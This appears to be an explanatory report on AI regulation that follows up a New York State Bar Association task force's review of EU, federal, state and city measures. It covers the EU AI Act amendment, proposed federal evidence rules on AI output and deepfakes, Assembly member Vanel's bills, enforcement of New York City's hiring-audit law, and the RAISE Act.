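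The amendment also weakened the Act's rule on AI literacy. Companies that develop or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. They must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU was concerned about the burden on smaller companies. New York's courts, by contrast, made AI training compulsory for judges and staff.

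The amendment reflects all three of the task force's functions of law. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, presented it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement carried by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. She said that the new dates would provide "greater legal certainty", and that the deepfake ban showed that new technology must not come at the expense of "our fundamental values". Fixed dates help companies that could not have complied without standards, but they may be less welcome to companies that had prepared for August 2026.

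The delay leaves people such as job applicants without the protection of the high-risk duties for at least sixteen more months. Some will wait longer, because the duties will not apply to a hiring tool already on the EU market on 2 December 2027 until its developer significantly changes the design. Developers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Until the duties apply, applicants have to rely on the data protection, discrimination and employment laws that the AI Act left in place.

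## The American laws and bills it reviewed, and what became of them

The appendix that summarized the EU's AI Act also covered American measures at the federal, state and city levels. Only President Biden's executive order and New York City's law on hiring software had legal force when the delegates voted in April 2024. President Trump has since revoked the order, and state auditors have found serious weaknesses in how the city enforces its law. The other measures were bills and a draft court rule, most of which have not been adopted.

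### President Biden's executive order

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 mainly gave instructions to federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security was to set up a board on AI threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity. The Commerce Department was to write guidance on labeling AI-generated content in government communications, and other agencies were to address algorithmic discrimination in areas such as criminal justice and federal benefits.

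The New York State Bar Association's task force doubted that anyone could enforce Biden's executive order on AI. It said that companies that made or sold AI tools would not have to follow what the agencies produced, and that people harmed by a discriminatory system would get no remedy. It thought Congress might have to act. The task force was right about remedies, but it overlooked the order's one binding requirement for companies. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to make developers report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests.

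A greater weakness was that the next president could revoke the order without Congress. The task force touched on this when it wrote that the order committed the federal government to AI security "at least under the current administration". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. But a New York statute now uses the order's 10^26 figure, and in 2026 a federal committee borrowed its definition of generative AI for a draft rule on deepfakes.

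### Evidence made by AI

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to produce enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that the process or system "produces an accurate result". Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo proposed changing "accurate" to "reliable". Their proposal would also require a party offering AI evidence to describe the software and show that it produced reliable results in that instance.

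Assembly member Clyde Vanel's bill, A8110, would have added a stricter test for AI evidence to New York's criminal and civil procedure. It distinguishes evidence that AI "creates", meaning new information, from evidence that AI "processes" to reach a conclusion. An AI-sharpened video might count as created evidence, and a facial recognition match as processed evidence. A party offering either kind would have to establish that the particular use of AI was reliable and accurate. Created evidence would also need substantial support from other admissible evidence, so the sharpened video could not be the only proof of who was at the scene.

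The task force called the goals of both proposals "laudable" because lawyers and judges often cannot tell how an AI system reached its result. This is a due process problem when the result helps convict someone. But because statutes and court rules are slow to change, the task force looked to trial judges for "at least an interim roadmap".

It also wrote that the proposals were aimed at deepfakes, which confuses the question of whether software is reliable with the question of whether a recording is genuine. Courts face the first question when evidence openly comes from a machine, such as a facial recognition match. A deepfake raises the second because it is presented as an ordinary recording. Proof that some software is reliable doesn't help if the party offering the recording denies using any.

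The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has treated the two separately. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains its reasoning in a report to the judiciary's main rules committee (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Experts who rely on AI must already satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. Rule 702 less clearly applies when the witness only "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to apply the same requirements to machine output offered without an expert. A judge would have to find the output more likely than not reliable, which is a stricter standard than authentication under Rule 901, where Grimm and Grossman had put their test.

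The public comments, which closed in February 2026, were mixed. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May the committee decided to hold off for now and revised the draft. The new version covers only AI and requires notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional cases, such as convincing validation tests. Under the proposed commentary, if nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, courts should usually exclude the answer unless the party can show a low error rate in some other way.

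The main rules committee agreed in June to hold the rule back, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The Advisory Committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026, where experts would consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The committee's reporter has also discussed repealing Rule 901(b)(9), but warned that this could make simple machine-generated evidence harder to authenticate, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review.

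The committee is holding a separate draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), in reserve. A party alleging a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that the item is fake. The other side would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee is waiting because few courts have faced the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

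The task force was right that formal rules would be slow, and more than two years later its interim answer is still in use. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* predicts that federal judges in Alexandria, Virginia, will keep taking AI questions case by case. That approach is tolerable for deepfakes as long as they stay rare in court, although judges will not develop much law from fifteen encounters. It works less well for AI output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School, who thinks the existing rules mostly suffice but finds one gap, which is that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A written rule would be fairly useful here, because one judge might exclude that testimony under general principles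 and another might admit it.

### Assembly member Vanel's bills

Vanel wrote most of the state bills in the appendix. Except in its remarks on the evidence bill, the task force described them without saying whether it supported them. It also mentioned an AI-drafted bill that Vanel had introduced on tenants' right to a copy of their lease.

| Bill | What it would do | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
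| AI evidence (A8110, now A1338) | Require proof that AI evidence is reliable and accurate | Died in committee in 2024; the new version is in the Assembly's Codes Committee |
| Political communications | Require a disclaimer on political messages with AI-generated images or video | The state budget of April 2024 introduced a narrower duty to label deceptive media |
| Synthetic media | Make it a felony to publish a fabricated recording within 60 days of an election in order to sway it | The 2024 budget law lets candidates seek a court order but created no such felony |
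| Fabricated recordings | Make it a crime to fabricate and publish a recording of someone, without consent and with intent to harm | A 2023 state law covers sexual deepfakes; this bill would go well beyond them |
| AI bill of rights (A8129, now A3265) | Give residents rights to safe systems, to explanations and to deal with a human instead | Vanel reintroduced it in 2025; it has not become law |
| User oaths (A8105, now A1342) | Make users of some AI systems swear to use them responsibly | In the Assembly's consumer affairs committee |
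| Licensing (A8195, now A3356) | Require licenses for high-risk systems | Died in committee in 2024; the new version is in the science and technology committee |

The task force's statement that the evidence bill had no Senate sponsor was slightly out of date. BillTrack50's *NY S08390* shows that a senator had introduced a matching bill on 26 January 2024. That bill also died at the end of the year. These failures are weak evidence of the bills' merits, since New York legislators introduce thousands of bills each session and most never leave committee.

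Some of the bills illustrate the task force's point that existing law already covers many AI risks. Most of the promises in the user oath are promises not to do things "in violation of applicable laws", so the bill would add few new restrictions on users. It would add paperwork, since operators would send the oaths to the attorney general, and a possible misdemeanor charge for lying in one. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A1342* limits the oath requirement to certain generative or surveillance systems, but that could still include an ordinary chatbot.

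The AI bill of rights, by contrast, is too strict. It would forbid anyone to design an automated system with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility of endangering the safety" of any New Yorker. No self-driving car could meet that standard, even if it were far safer than a human driver.

### The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act

Vanel's licensing bill is the most ambitious of the group. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, it has four parts: general regulation of advanced AI, registration and licensing of high-risk systems, an ethical code of conduct, and a ban on developing or operating certain systems.

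An "advanced" system is any software that autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence. It counts as high-risk if its capabilities "can cause significant harm" to people's liberty or to their emotional, psychological, financial, physical or privacy interests, or if it has significant implications for governance, infrastructure or the environment. A director would assess systems and decide which had to register. The New York Department of State could then issue or refuse a license at its discretion, and could later revoke, cancel or suspend it.

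Vanel's test is very broad because it depends on what a system could do to someone, whereas the EU's law lists particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. A dating app that learns its users' tastes could do significant emotional harm, and tax software could do significant financial harm. In practice, the director would decide which systems the test covered, and developers would have trouble predicting those decisions. The bill therefore provides little legal certainty, which the task force listed among the functions of law.

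Licensing would let the state stop a dangerous system before its release. This is a serious argument for licensing a small number of very capable models, but the bill does not separate them from dating apps, for which the argument is poor.

A license requirement covering every sector would fit the task force's four factors for setting strictness only if the director mostly decided how strict to be in each case. Vanel reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and it was still in committee as of its latest action on 7 January 2026, according to Legilist's *A 3356*. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a different approach from other legislators, a proposed New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act that would regulate high-risk decision systems across various industries.

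### New York City's Local Law 144

The task force thought the city's law requiring published bias audits of hiring software was limited in scope. The law covers hiring and promotion but apparently not pay, dismissal or the monitoring of staff. It also protects only people who apply, so it does not cover tools that select which potential candidates a recruiter contacts. The task force wrote that there was "no data as of this writing" on whether the law worked.

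For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the bias audits and for the notices that tell applicants about the software. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. An employer can conclude that its tool does not "substantially assist or replace" its managers' judgment because the managers make the real decisions. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit or notice is lawful, which makes compliance very hard to check.

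In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints, and it had received two in about two years. The number may be low partly because complaints got lost. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% did not reach the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

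The gap between one case and 17 is some of the best evidence for educating regulators, as the task force wants, since the department had a law to enforce but apparently failed to notice when companies were breaking it. Training would not fix the 311 line or the clause that lets employers exempt themselves. Neither the study nor the audit measured discrimination, so it remains unknown whether the law has made hiring fairer.

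### The RAISE Act

The appendix did not include New York's most important AI law since 2024, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it imposes transparency and risk-management duties on developers of "frontier models", the most advanced general-purpose models. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but they will not need a license.

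The Act closely matches recommendation 3, particularly the adopted text, because it is a new law aimed at a danger that courts would otherwise address too late. It fits recommendation 4 less well because its trigger, like the EU's, is technical. The threshold is more than 10^26 operations of training computation, the figure from Biden's order and ten times the EU's threshold. Hochul vetoed a health privacy bill from the same session that would have given state regulators another general law to apply to AI.

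The New York State Bar Association (NYSBA) seems to have taken no public position on the RAISE Act. Its list of legislative memoranda, as of March 2026, included none on the act. The list did include memoranda on octopus farming and the color of wind turbine blades, both from members who work on animal law, so the association's groups clearly comment on subjects well outside the courts. Pennello (2026), in *The New York State Bar Association’s Government Relations 2026 Legislative Session Update*, counted more than 100 memoranda from sections and committees that session but named no AI bill. Searches for NYSBA's views may also turn up the New York State Broadcasters Association, which has the same initials and lobbies on AI bills.

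### The broadband letter and federal preemption

The only AI item on the list is a letter to New York's US senators from Sweet (2025), then NYSBA's president. Sweet wrote on 26 June 2025 to oppose a provision the Senate was considering, which would have given states federal broadband money only if they stopped regulating AI for ten years.

In the letter, Kathleen Sweet first argued that the provision would deprive rural New Yorkers of broadband just as legal services faced severe cuts. NYSBA had found in 2020 that poor technological infrastructure in rural areas was an obstacle to justice. Sweet also objected that the provision tied broadband money to an unrelated policy that "interferes with state sovereignty and consumer protection". She did not defend any particular AI law, and she cited the 2024 task force only as having "supported the study of responsible development" of AI regulation,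 which is weaker than the adopted text of recommendation 3. A stronger argument would have been that a ten-year ban would stop New York's legislature from acting on that recommendation.

The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (DeSantis, 2025, *NYSBA Opposes Senate Legislation Linking Broadband Funding to Prohibition of Artificial Intelligence*). Given that margin, one bar association's letter is very unlikely to have changed the outcome. Sweet also asked NYSBA's AI committee to study the issue.

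Trump revived the idea within six months. On 11 December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers onerous. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt them. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states with such laws, as far as federal law allows. Sweet had opposed much the same link between broadband and AI regulation.

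Only Congress, or a court that finds a conflict with the Constitution or federal law, can override a state statute; an executive order cannot do so by itself. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws, so New York's developers and regulators still had to prepare for the RAISE Act to take effect on 1 January.
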